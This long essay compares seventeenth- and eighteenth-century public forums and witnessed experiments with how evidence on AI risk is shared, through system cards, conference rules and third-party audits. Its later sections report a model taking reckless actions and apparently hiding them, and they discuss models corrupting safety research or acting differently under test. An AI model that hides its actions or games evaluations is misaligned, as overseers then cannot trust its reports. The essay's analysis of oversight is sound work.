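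Principle mattered more in the fight over printing. Robertson's *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered* (2020) defends a modified version of Habermas's account and rejects the common view that Parliament ended pre-publication censorship almost by accident. In December 1694, a few months before the Licensing Act lapsed, John Locke circulated a memorandum against it among his allies in Parliament. He compared censorship to tying a man's hands for fear that he might turn violent, and thought it was enough for printers to answer in court for anything unlawful they printed. Even so, Robertson concedes that the public sphere Habermas described did not exist in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries.

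### What went on in the salons

The host of a Paris salon chose the guests, so nobody could get in just by paying. Historians disagree about what the guests were there for. In *The Republic of Letters* (1994), Dena Goodman describes salons as working institutions of the Enlightenment. Her evidence comes largely from the letters and papers of a few hostesses, including Marie-Thérèse Geoffrin, Julie de Lespinasse and Suzanne Necker. She presents them as serious women who educated themselves and kept order among quarrelsome writers. Geoffrin served dinner in the early afternoon, which left hours for talk, and kept Mondays for artists and Wednesdays for men of letters.

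Antoine Lilti places the same salons within Parisian high society. He too uses letters and memoirs, along with reports by police who watched foreign visitors and noted where they dined. In his account, politeness was an aristocratic code, women did not govern the conversation, and writers came partly for pensions and introductions. He thinks salons affected the wider public mainly through this patronage.

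Lilti and other critics object that Goodman used too few sources, and Jolanta Pekacz adds that Goodman set out to support Habermas's thesis rather than test it. A hostess's own papers naturally show her salon at its most purposeful. Police reports tend to understate that purpose, since an informer could list titled guests more easily than he could follow a discussion of philosophy. Lilti has the better evidence about who had power, and Goodman about how the gatherings ran. A writer could disregard rank and get a serious hearing at Geoffrin's table, but he still depended on her for further invitations, and some writers also relied on her for pensions.

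### Nobles, officials and clergy

Habermas tied the new public to the rising middle class, but research on who joined the reading clubs, salons and Masonic lodges does not fit this well. *The Public Sphere and the Habermas Debate* (Gestrich 2006), a review of this research, reports that the typical members in Germany, France, Italy and to some extent Britain were nobles, officials, academics and clergy, with only a few from business families. Timothy Blanning, in *The Culture of Power and the Power of Culture* (2002), called the public sphere "more like Noah's Ark than a merchantman". This partly supports Habermas, because people of different ranks did meet together. But most of them were already privileged, so their good manners towards one another are weak evidence that a labourer could have joined in.

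States also did much to create the public that Habermas set against them. Governments needed postal routes and opened them to private letters, which gave printers a regular supply of news. Courts licensed newspapers, gave them official reports and read them to learn about other courts. Wars increased demand for news. One historian found that military news filled 70% to 90% of several German papers in the summer of 1694. Rulers supplied much of such news as propaganda, but people read the papers aloud in taverns and coffee houses and drew their own conclusions. Around 1700, professors at the new university of Halle offered classes in reading newspapers so that students could reason about affairs of state.

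Lake and Pincus (2006), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere in Early Modern England*, find an even earlier example, in which ministers of Elizabeth I stirred up opinion in and outside Parliament to press her to marry, settle the succession and execute Mary Stuart. Catholic and Puritan critics then used the same methods against the government. Everyone involved regarded appeals to the public as an emergency measure and called their opponents' appeals sedition.

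Blanning concluded that the public sphere was "both the creation and the extension of the state". That seems too strong for the London coffee houses, which a king tried to close, but it fits Bavaria. Censors there protected reformers who published criticism, provided that they did not criticize the ruler personally. After the government uncovered an alleged conspiracy by a secret society, the Illuminati, in the mid-1780s, this protection gave way to a campaign against the Enlightenment. Gestrich admits that historians have not found a convincing replacement for Habermas's overall account. They have mainly shown that the growth of the middle class is not enough to explain the rise of the public sphere.

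### Exclusion and the limits of polite equality

Joan Landes argued in *Women and the Public Sphere in the Age of the French Revolution* (1988) that excluding women was part of how the new public defined itself. This challenges the defense of Habermas that treats narrow membership as a fault later generations corrected. On her reading, the new public set itself against the world of the salons, and its writers, Rousseau above all, linked plain and reasonable speech with men, and artifice and intrigue with the women of court society. In October 1793 the revolutionary Convention banned women's political clubs. Landes relies heavily on published political thought, so she documents how men justified the exclusion better than how women evaded it. If she is right, admitting excluded people is only a start, because the existing members have already decided what counts as a reasonable way to speak.

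The philosopher Nancy Fraser used this history to object to the rule of disregarding rank. In "Rethinking the Public Sphere" (1990), she denied that people can set status aside and talk as if they were equals. Status affects who speaks first, who interrupts and whose manner sounds sensible. She cited research in which men interrupted women more often and talked for longer. A rule against mentioning these differences leaves them in place and makes it harder for the people they hurt to complain. Fraser wanted participants to discuss inequality openly, and she thought that a fair debate requires roughly equal social conditions.

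Much of her evidence concerns people talking face to face. In an anonymous written forum, nobody can interrupt, and accent and dress do not matter. Fluency, free time and knowledge of the expected style still matter, so anonymity only partly solves the problem.

Fraser also rejected the idea that one arena is better than several. She used the word "counterpublic" for a separate arena in which people excluded from the dominant public can debate among themselves and form their own claims. (Robertson notes that the term goes back to Oskar Negt and Alexander Kluge, who wrote of a single counterpublic.) Her main example was American feminism, which had its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Women in the movement worked out terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" for experiences that the wider public had hardly discussed, and then brought the terms to that public. Fraser accepted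 that some counterpublics are undemocratic. Her argument also depends on counterpublics addressing the wider public, because a group that develops a vocabulary but talks only to itself persuades nobody else.

### What Habermas conceded

Habermas replied in the preface to a new German edition in 1990 and in the essay "Further Reflections on the Public Sphere" (1992). He admitted that he had neglected women and that their exclusion had shaped the political public from the beginning. He also accepted that he had underrated popular movements with their own culture, that competing publics had existed all along, and that his story of decline into passive consumption was too simple.

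Habermas still thought the core of his historical argument was sound, as Gestrich reports, though historians of the early modern period have mostly disagreed. He also defended the principle of openness. When a public claims to speak for everyone, he argued, the people it shuts out can use that claim against it, as the labour and women's movements did. Olympe de Gouges did so in 1791, when she rewrote the Declaration of the Rights of Man as a declaration of the rights of woman. The principle did not protect her from the revolutionary government, which executed her for her political writings two years later, within a week of banning women's clubs.

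### What kept the debate going

Legal protection seems to have mattered more to the coffee houses' survival than rules about seating. A magistrate licensed each keeper under an act of Parliament, so the king could not easily withdraw the licence when the talk annoyed him. Researchers who test an AI model through an ordinary customer account lack that protection, because the company can close the account. A legal right to keep testing and to publish unwelcome results would be closer to the old licence. But magistrates attached tests of loyalty to the licence, and the king's bond made keepers act as informers, so any such right for researchers should regulate dangerous conduct without restricting their conclusions.

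Coffee-house keepers also had money at stake. They earned their living from customers of every party, and they organised when the king threatened it. The treasury had an interest too, since coffee and similar drinks brought in a little under 2% of excise revenue in the mid-1670s and over 4% by 1685. During the ban, tax collectors asked for a reduction in what they owed. A salon hostess or a Bavarian minister could end a discussion by withdrawing support. A forum on AI risk would be safer if it were funded by many small subscribers or an irrevocable endowment than by one large donor, especially a company whose models it discusses. A drawback of relying on paying customers is that the host may give them the kind of debate they enjoy.

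This evidence explains how venues survived, but a venue can survive for centuries while spreading nonsense. A rule of equality may well have improved the discussion, but it did not keep the venues running. Designers who put all their effort into equality may neglect the things that keep a venue running.

### Rival forums in AI research

AI research offers a rough test of Fraser's case for several arenas, because two neighbouring fields have developed their own venues. AI ethics concentrates on harms such as discrimination by systems already in use, and AI safety on dangerous capabilities, misuse and loss of control. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025 to see how far the fields engage with each other. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the two main ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier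 collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the concerns of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into four groups by whether each score was low, meaning below 3. They left out 19 papers whose full text they didn't have.

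| Group | What the papers do | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or no engagement with the other field | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Include both sets of concerns but avoid the disagreements | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | Engage with the disagreements and look for shared problems | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
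| Radical confrontation | Attack the other field's approach | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

The overall disengagement figure of 95.4% sounds worse than it is. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise may have no reason to discuss ethics research, and the study does not compare these two fields with any other neighbouring pair. The stronger evidence is that roughly 85% of the papers that mention the other field do no more than mention it.

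The scoring also has weaknesses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. The counts for the three small groups are therefore uncertain. The main result is more reliable, because even if the model missed as many engaged papers as it found, more than 90% would still be disengaged.

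Separate venues seem to have helped each field develop its own subjects. Only ethics papers dealt much with facial recognition or with people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, while backdoor attacks and collusion between AI agents appeared mostly in safety papers. But some problems involve both fields. One paper in the collection reports that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, a problem that a forum devoted only to safety or only to fairness might easily miss.

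The fields also share the problem that matters most to a forum on AI risk evidence, which is what it takes to support a claim that a system is safe. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three quarters from each field discussed this problem. Another language model sorted the papers, and nobody independently checked its work. Both fields have papers questioning whether popular tests measure what people think they do.

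The study covers formal papers, so it could have missed arguments on LessWrong or social media. Neither field is a counterpublic in Fraser's full sense, since both have conferences and professional researchers. Still, the results suggest that people in rival forums do not start talking to each other just because both forums exist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend organised disagreement, such as adversarial workshops and joint attempts to make a system misbehave. A simpler rule would have each forum send its most disputed findings to a reviewer chosen by the other and publish the review beside the original.

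## The case for witnessed experiments over open conversation

A reviewer chosen by a rival forum can judge whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results, but usually has to accept the results themselves. Coffee-house critics seldom had this problem because they could see the play, but people who argued about nature did, since their evidence often came from an event that only a few had seen. In the 1660s, a group of English experimenters addressed this problem by performing experiments in front of chosen witnesses and publishing long, detailed reports for everyone else. Much of the evidence on AI risk also comes from tests that few people see, so the Royal Society of London, which these experimenters founded in 1660, may be a better model for handling it than the coffee house.

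Shapin and Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985) is the best-known study of witnessed experiments. It follows a quarrel between the wealthy experimenter Robert Boyle and the philosopher Thomas Hobbes over a machine that removed air from a glass globe.

### Boyle's pump and its witnesses

Boyle's assistant Robert Hooke and the instrument maker Ralph Greatorex built the air pump in 1658 and 1659. Its globe held about thirty quarts and sat on a brass cylinder with a leather-topped piston inside. The operator pulled the piston down, opened a tap so that air spread from the globe into the cylinder, closed the tap and pushed that air out through a valve. Each stroke removed less air than the last and took more effort, and air leaked back in around the seals. The globes also tended to crack, and Boyle mended them with a paste of quicklime and cheese scrapings.

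Boyle wanted the air pump mainly for one experiment, which Shapin and Schaffer (1985) describe in the chapter "Seeing and Believing." He filled a three-foot glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish of mercury, where the column settled at about 29 inches. If air pressure was holding the mercury up, the column should fall as the pump removed the air. He lowered the tube into the pump's glass globe, and after a quarter of an hour of pumping, the mercury stood only about an inch above the level in the dish. Boyle attributed that remaining inch to leaks in the pump.

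Few people could check Boyle's air-pump results for themselves, because the pump was expensive and hard to work. Shapin and Schaffer could trace fewer than ten pumps in the decade after its invention. Boyle therefore borrowed a rule from the criminal courts, as Shapin (1984) explains in *Pump and Circumstance*. Two witnesses could convict a man of murder where one could not, even if the two were equally believable. Boyle repeated the mercury experiment in front of the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, and named them in print. Hooke drew up rules for a register in which several of those present would sign the record of each experiment.

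### Reports for people who were not there

Boyle also wrote for people who would never see the pump. He used what Shapin calls "virtual witnessing", reporting experiments in enough detail that readers would accept them as if they had watched. Boyle apologised for his long sentences but said he would rather break the rules of rhetoric than leave out something useful. He paid for engravings that showed the actual machine, including its shadows, although a simple diagram would have been cheaper. He reported failed experiments to reassure beginners and to avoid being suspected of hiding awkward results. He also left "a conspicuous interval" on the page between what had happened and what he thought it meant.

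The reports were also supposed to let readers repeat the experiments, but they mostly failed to. Seven years after the first trials, Boyle had heard of only one or two other working pumps. In the 1670s he warned that anyone who tried to repeat his experiments "will find it no easy task". According to Shapin and Schaffer, nobody built a pump from the text alone, and everyone who succeeded had seen one at work or had help from someone who had. Experimenters in Germany and Florence owned full descriptions but never built one.

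A long, candid report can therefore persuade readers without giving them a way to check it. Length and candor also make a system card convincing, and a company that wanted to mislead people could imitate both.

The experimenters' facts also depended on theory more than they seemed to. In *Organising the Experimental Life*, Schuster (2008) argues that the early Royal Society never dealt in facts free of theory. He says its members published theoretical claims as if they were simple observations, and went on philosophising with less open conflict. A model's deception rate likewise depends on how the tester defines deception.

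### Huygens's disputed result

The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens saw experiments with the pump in London in April 1661 and built his own that autumn. To test it, he stood a tube of water upside down inside the globe. The water fell as he pumped, just as Boyle's mercury had. In December he tried again after removing the dissolved air from the water, and the water stayed up however much he pumped. When he let a small bubble into the tube, the water fell.

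Huygens concluded that his pump was better than Boyle's, and that an unknown fluid, thinner than air, normally pushed the water down. Boyle replied that Huygens had not pumped out enough air. Huygens answered that he had done the experiment more than thirty times. Nobody in England could produce the effect during 1662, but the Royal Society's pump was in poor repair for much of that year. The two sides had to know which pump was sound to know whether the result was real, but they judged each pump partly by whether it gave the right result. The sociologist Harry Collins later named this circle the experimenter's regress.

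The dispute ended in the summer of 1663, when Huygens came to London and produced the effect with Hooke on the Society's own rebuilt pump. Letters and a redesigned Dutch pump had failed to settle it. The effect was real, but Huygens was wrong to attribute it to a mysterious fluid. Modern explanations involve surface tension and the attraction between water and glass, among other things.

AI evaluators face the same circular problem. If an outside test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack it or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Boyle suggested measuring how much air was left in the globe of his air pump by putting a gauge inside, such as a small bladder that swelled as the air thinned. Evaluators can similarly check a test by first trying it on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test misses the planted fault, its failure to find faults in other models is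 weak evidence that they have none.

Huygens's visit to London is also a precedent for settling disputes like the invented one in which a researcher and a developer reported different deception rates. The two sides could meet, agree on a definition of deception and a model version, and run both sets of prompts together. That would probably achieve more in a week than the letters did in eighteen months.

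### The closed room

Hobbes published his attack in August 1661 as a dialogue with an imaginary experimenter. He asks why only about fifty men meet at Gresham College, and whether anyone may come and give an opinion. The experimenter admits that "the place where they meet is not public". Hobbes replies that the master of the place could turn the fifty into a hundred whenever he pleased, so a large number of witnesses proves little if one person chooses them all. He adds that unless everyone watched the same trial at the same time, their reports deserve the same suspicion as any other testimony.

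Hobbes also argued that the pump was bound to leak, because the leather could not touch the brass at every point and the force of pumping would stretch the cylinder. His description of the machine was accurate, though he had no picture of it. Boyle soon designed a new pump with its cylinder under water, and Shapin and Schaffer think it very likely that Hobbes's attack prompted the change. But Hobbes's main conclusion was wrong. He believed that the globe was always full and that a violent wind killed the animals inside it.

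Boyle complained that Hobbes had contributed no new experiment. Requiring one to join the debate would have excluded nearly everyone, since hardly anyone had an air pump. Hobbes's case suggests that a forum should accept criticism from people who have only read the report, because they may find a real fault in the apparatus even if they misjudge the result.

Hobbes was largely right that entry to experiments was restricted. In *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, Shapin found that most experiments took place in private homes, where visitors gained entry through their social standing, their reputation or a letter of introduction. Boyle never named more than three witnesses to an experiment. A rule that the Royal Society drafted in 1663 required outsiders to leave when the president took the chair, but allowed barons and privy councillors to stay. Fellows sat where they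 liked, regardless of rank, and addressed the president rather than one another, as members of the House of Commons address the Speaker.

Even some of the people in the room did not count as witnesses. Boyle's assistants usually operated the apparatus for him, but his reports mention them mostly when something breaks. Shapin's explanation is that people trusted a gentleman's word partly because nobody paid him for it. That was snobbish, but it is reasonable to be suspicious of paid testimony, including AI companies' reports on their own products. Ignoring the assistants also wasted the knowledge of the people who knew the machine best. A better rule would be to ask the engineers who ran a test to sign the report, and to let them note where they disagree with it.

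### Experiments in the coffee house

The experimenters and the coffee-house public were never entirely separate. Shapin notes that small groups of fellows met at Garraway's and Jonathan's in the 1670s and occasionally performed experiments in coffee houses.

Larry Stewart's history *The Rise of Public Science* (1992) describes the public lectures that followed. In 1698 the clergyman John Harris began giving free lectures on mathematics at the Marine Coffee House, paid for by a brewer who was also a member of Parliament. Other lecturers soon charged Londoners to watch experiments with air pumps, which instrument makers had begun to sell by then. William Whiston, who had lost Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge for heresy, lectured on astronomy at Button's coffee house with the help of Addison and Steele. Merchants and investors attended these lectures partly to learn which new engines and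 schemes might work.

The lectures brought experiments to people whom Boyle would not have received at home, but they began about forty years after his first trials. A lecturer who lived on ticket sales also had a strong incentive to choose experiments that worked. His audience could see a known result for themselves and ask questions about it, but they rarely settled a dispute.

Two scholars have connected science more closely with Habermas's account. The sociologist David Zaret argued in 1992 that Habermas had neglected religion, science and printing in seventeenth-century England. After a civil war in which rival sects all claimed to speak for God, experimental science gave educated people an example of agreement reached through evidence, which made it easier to believe that public opinion could be reasonable. The historian Thomas Broman argued in 1998 that science and the public sphere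 developed together in the eighteenth century. Critics and natural philosophers both claimed to speak for reason in general rather than for a patron, and published for readers who could in principle judge for themselves.

If Zaret and Broman are right, the choice between the laboratory and the coffee house is partly false, because experimenters needed a public to accept their facts, and that public took some of its standards of argument from the experimenters. But both arguments are mainly about what people believed, and most of Boyle's readers could judge for themselves only in principle.

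### The Claude Mythos Preview documents

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good test of how far these methods carry over to AI. As Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) explain in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected defenders. Almost everyone else therefore had to rely on written reports.

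Anthropic published the system card on 7 April. According to *Overview*, an online guide to the card, it is 244 pages long and was the first to appear without a general commercial release of the model. Like Boyle, Anthropic reported failures. A passage reproduced in the online post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and a few in which earlier versions seemingly hid what they had done.

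A separate risk report covers the danger that a model working inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they might help people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive. Its technical employees, including an internal team whose job is to challenge the report, could read the full text. Anthropic also promised the full text to some external reviewers and said it would ask every reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful safeguard that Boyle's readers did not have, but it is open to Hobbes's objection if the company selects the reviewers.

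Outsiders did examine the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated its hacking abilities, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute published an assessment of what it meant for cybersecurity. Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, contributed findings to the system card.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the card. It revised its summary of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report, and it removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Eleos could have caught the outdated summary because it had its own report, but a reader without the transcripts could not have caught the misattributed quotation.

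Some claims in such documents are much easier to check than others. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepts Anthropic's account of the model's hacking skill because the company had publicly identified numerous bugs and large technology firms were cooperating with it, so a false claim would soon have backfired. This is a good argument, because a program's maintainers can confirm a bug without seeing the model that found it. It does not help with claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or seldom deceives anyone, since these give outsiders nothing to inspect. To accept those claims, readers have to trust that Anthropic searched hard enough, chose its examples fairly and redacted nothing that would change the conclusion.

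The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight earlier release documents from four companies and found that the evidence that mattered most to the release decision often stayed inside the company. Samadi rates a document more highly when a reader can follow the steps from a test result to a risk threshold, a safeguard and a decision to release. This is one person's reading, and an argument that readers can follow can still start from a bad measurement. But such an argument would at least show critics which step to challenge.

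### A proposal for NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already asks authors to complete a checklist on whether others could reproduce their work. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that it should add stricter rules for papers that call a frontier model safe enough to release, adequately protected or below a danger threshold. They say the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce, a problem they call "evidential inversion". They give Mythos Preview as an example, although they consider its disclosure the most cooperative they could observe.

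Authors would list every safety claim in the paper, with the exact model version they tested, the test conditions and the main uncertainties. They would then place each claim in one of three tiers. The examples below come from an imaginary paper in the proposal.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion | Training raised refusals on a public set of harmful prompts from 71% to 94% |
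| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion | The model stays below a weapons-risk threshold on 2,400 private prompts |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Background only | Ninety days of monitoring found no escalation of incidents |

The most useful part is the rule that companies could keep restricted evidence secret but could not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. The first year would need only the checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people, made up of academics and staff of government AI institutes, would examine at most five papers. Later, accepted papers would carry a label showing their tier, and the conference could reject authors who claimed confidentiality in bad faith.

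Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections, including that some tests are too dangerous to publish. They reply that a confidential panel can examine such tests, as ethics boards examine patients' records. They admit that a panel could leak or fall under the companies' influence, so they propose fixed terms, access logs and a rule that members may not judge anyone they have worked with in the past five years. These precautions are sensible, but they will shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

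Another objection is that tests before release may not predict how a model behaves in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree, and would require authors to state the gap between testing and use. This requirement would not close the gap, but it would stop authors from ignoring it.

The remaining two objections are harder to dismiss. Strict rules might drive companies away from the conference, and companies may not need its approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that their own publications lack. That may be true of research papers, but the rules would not apply to system cards, which companies publish on their own websites. Anthropic, for example, did not need a conference's permission to publish the system card for Mythos Preview. The proposal would improve the research that system cards cite and give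 critics a standard to quote, but it would not make companies show anyone the evidence behind a release.

### Where the likeness fails

Anyone with enough money and skill could in principle build a rival to Boyle's air pump, as Huygens did, and use it to test Boyle's claims about air. A critic of Mythos Preview cannot do the equivalent. Training a comparable model costs far more than an air pump did, and even a company that can afford it would not be repeating Anthropic's experiment, because a system card makes claims about one particular product. If a rival company trains its own model and finds it honest, that is very weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview is honest.

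Replication should be easier for AI models than it was for air pumps. Huygens needed months to build a pump that still differed from Boyle's, while a company can copy a model's files exactly and give them to an evaluator. The obstacles are commercial secrecy and the risk of theft, which is serious for a model with strong hacking skills.

Unlike air, models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Boyle's leaky pump could not alter the register, but Anthropic's risk report has to consider whether a model might corrupt the research meant to assess it. This is a reason for some witnesses to keep their own records on their own computers.

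Virtual witnessing is therefore weakest for claims that an unreleased model is safe, which are the claims AI companies most need people to believe. A joint test like the one Huygens and Hooke carried out could still settle many disputes, but only if the company lets its critics take part or the law requires it to.

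## The case for inspectors who examine AI systems on the public's behalf

A joint test lets a few critics take part, but everyone else still has to trust their account of it. Most people could not interpret the raw results of a hacking test even if the company published all of them. A forum on AI risk could therefore help readers judge inspectors instead of asking them to judge the evidence. These inspectors would be people or bodies with the skill and access to examine a model on the public's behalf. Airline passengers already rely on inspectors, since hardly any of them have read their plane's maintenance records.

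### Judging people instead of evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig made the basic argument in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). A layperson may have no evidence for a claim but good reason to think that an expert has some. Hardwig argued that this is a good reason to believe the claim, and often a better one than anything the layperson could work out alone. He accepted that thinking for oneself is therefore sometimes irrational. Scientists depend on one another too. Hardwig gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

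Relying on inspectors is also practical for AI, because developers replace their models so often that a reader who masters one system card soon has to start again. A reader who learns whether an inspector is reliable can use that knowledge for every model the inspector examines. Customers need this help as much as citizens do. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) treat AI capabilities as what economists call a credence good, something whose quality buyers cannot judge for themselves, so buyers rely on test scores instead.

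In a 1991 essay, Hardwig added that trusting experts means trusting their character as well as their competence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could do this sensibly when two experts disagree. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), he listed five kinds of evidence:

- the experts' arguments, because a novice can notice who answers objections without following every technical step
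- the number of other experts who agree with each side
- credentials, and the opinions of people who assess experts
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best guide. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Goldman was more cautious about counting how many experts agree, because experts who only repeat a colleague's opinion add no support to it.

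AI inspectors can build a good track record more easily by warning of dangers than by reassuring the public. A year without a disaster does little to confirm a report that a model is safe, because an unsafe model might also cause no disaster in that time. Similarly, Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's hacking skill were easier to check than its claims about safety.

### What experts cannot decide for everyone

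Habermas worried about this kind of dependence soon after his book on the public sphere. In the 1960s essay "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", he compared three relationships between experts, politicians and the public. In the decisionistic model, experts supply facts, politicians choose the goals, and the public can only approve or reject the politicians. In the technocratic model, the facts seem to leave one sensible option, and politicians carry it out. Habermas preferred a pragmatistic model, taken from John Dewey, in which experts and politicians question each other and the public's needs guide what the experts investigate. He thought military secrecy and bureaucracy kept much of this exchange out of public view. In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), he went further and argued that governments that present political choices as technical problems leave the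 public with nothing to discuss.

If an inspector announces only that an AI system is safe, the public is in much the same position as in the decisionistic model, able to approve or reject the verdict but not to debate it. The word "safe" combines a factual judgment about how likely a harm is with a political judgment about how much of it people should accept. Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts applies only to the factual judgment. Inspectors' skill in testing AI systems gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should bear, so they should report the risk and leave the acceptable limit to elected bodies and public debate.

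### What a frontier AI audit would involve

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for such inspectors. In an audit, as they define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from the plan.

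The plan covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An audit limited to a company's main chatbot, for example, might find it well controlled but miss a riskier model that only employees use. A company can change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so Brundage and colleagues want certificates to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change.

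They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support. The dates are their estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would start soon.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several model versions, some private documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Now |
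| AAL-2, moderate | Months; logs, safety documents, staff interviews, a partial view of the model's workings | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, and authority to examine any decision | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
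| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a leading AI company, so cost is a poor reason to refuse the lower levels.

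The more serious limitation is that AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits mainly catch mistakes. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and even an AAL-2 auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. These audits can reassure someone who thinks a company is honest but careless, but they offer much less to someone who suspects it of lying, and that suspicion is a common reason for wanting an inspector. The example conclusions are still better than a simple pass mark, because each is narrow enough for later evidence to prove it wrong.

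### What older industries suggest

Brundage and colleagues look for precedents in food, consumer products, aviation, computer security and finance. Milk is tested at the farm, at the factory and again through random government sampling, so one test may catch a fault that another misses. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company founded in the nineteenth century, shows that manufacturers will pay for inspection when customers look for its mark. Companies also hire "penetration testers" to try to break into their networks. A successful break-in shows that a network is vulnerable, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it is secure, just as an AI test that finds no dangerous ability is weaker evidence that the system has none.

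Aviation has an excellent safety record, but its inspectors have also failed badly. American regulators had delegated so much of their work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its own 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests perceived "undue pressure" from management. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron collapsed in scandal. Brundage and colleagues therefore do not want auditors to consult for the companies they audit or to depend on any one of them for much of their income.

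Inspectors in all these industries had an established basis for their judgments, which AI lacks. Financial auditors apply accounting rules, and food inspectors can draw on a century of research into what makes people ill. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing regulation contains few substantive safety standards for AI and mostly requires companies to have a policy. An auditor can verify that a company followed its policy, but the policy may be bad.

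### Four kinds of inspector

Inspectors with the most legal power do not necessarily tell the public the most.

| Inspector | Legal power over companies | Access | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | None | Whatever companies agree to, sometimes before release | None, though the UK institute publishes many results |
| European Commission | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | Documents and the model itself | No general duty, and it must protect trade secrets |
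| Private evaluators, such as METR and Irregular | None | Usually the same as an ordinary customer's; more by contract | Depends on the contract |
| Licensed verifiers (proposed) | A government licence to judge companies' safety frameworks | Congress would have to define it | Congress would have to define it |

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that ignores the Commission therefore risks a fine, while it can decline an invitation from the British institute without penalty. But a published British test is more useful than a confidential European one to a reader who wants to know what a model can do.

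Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private firms under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to match industry salaries and keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should control all AI oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample, though one well-staffed institute does not show that most governments could build another. Founded in 2023 to inform governments about risks from advanced AI, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), describes its testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body.

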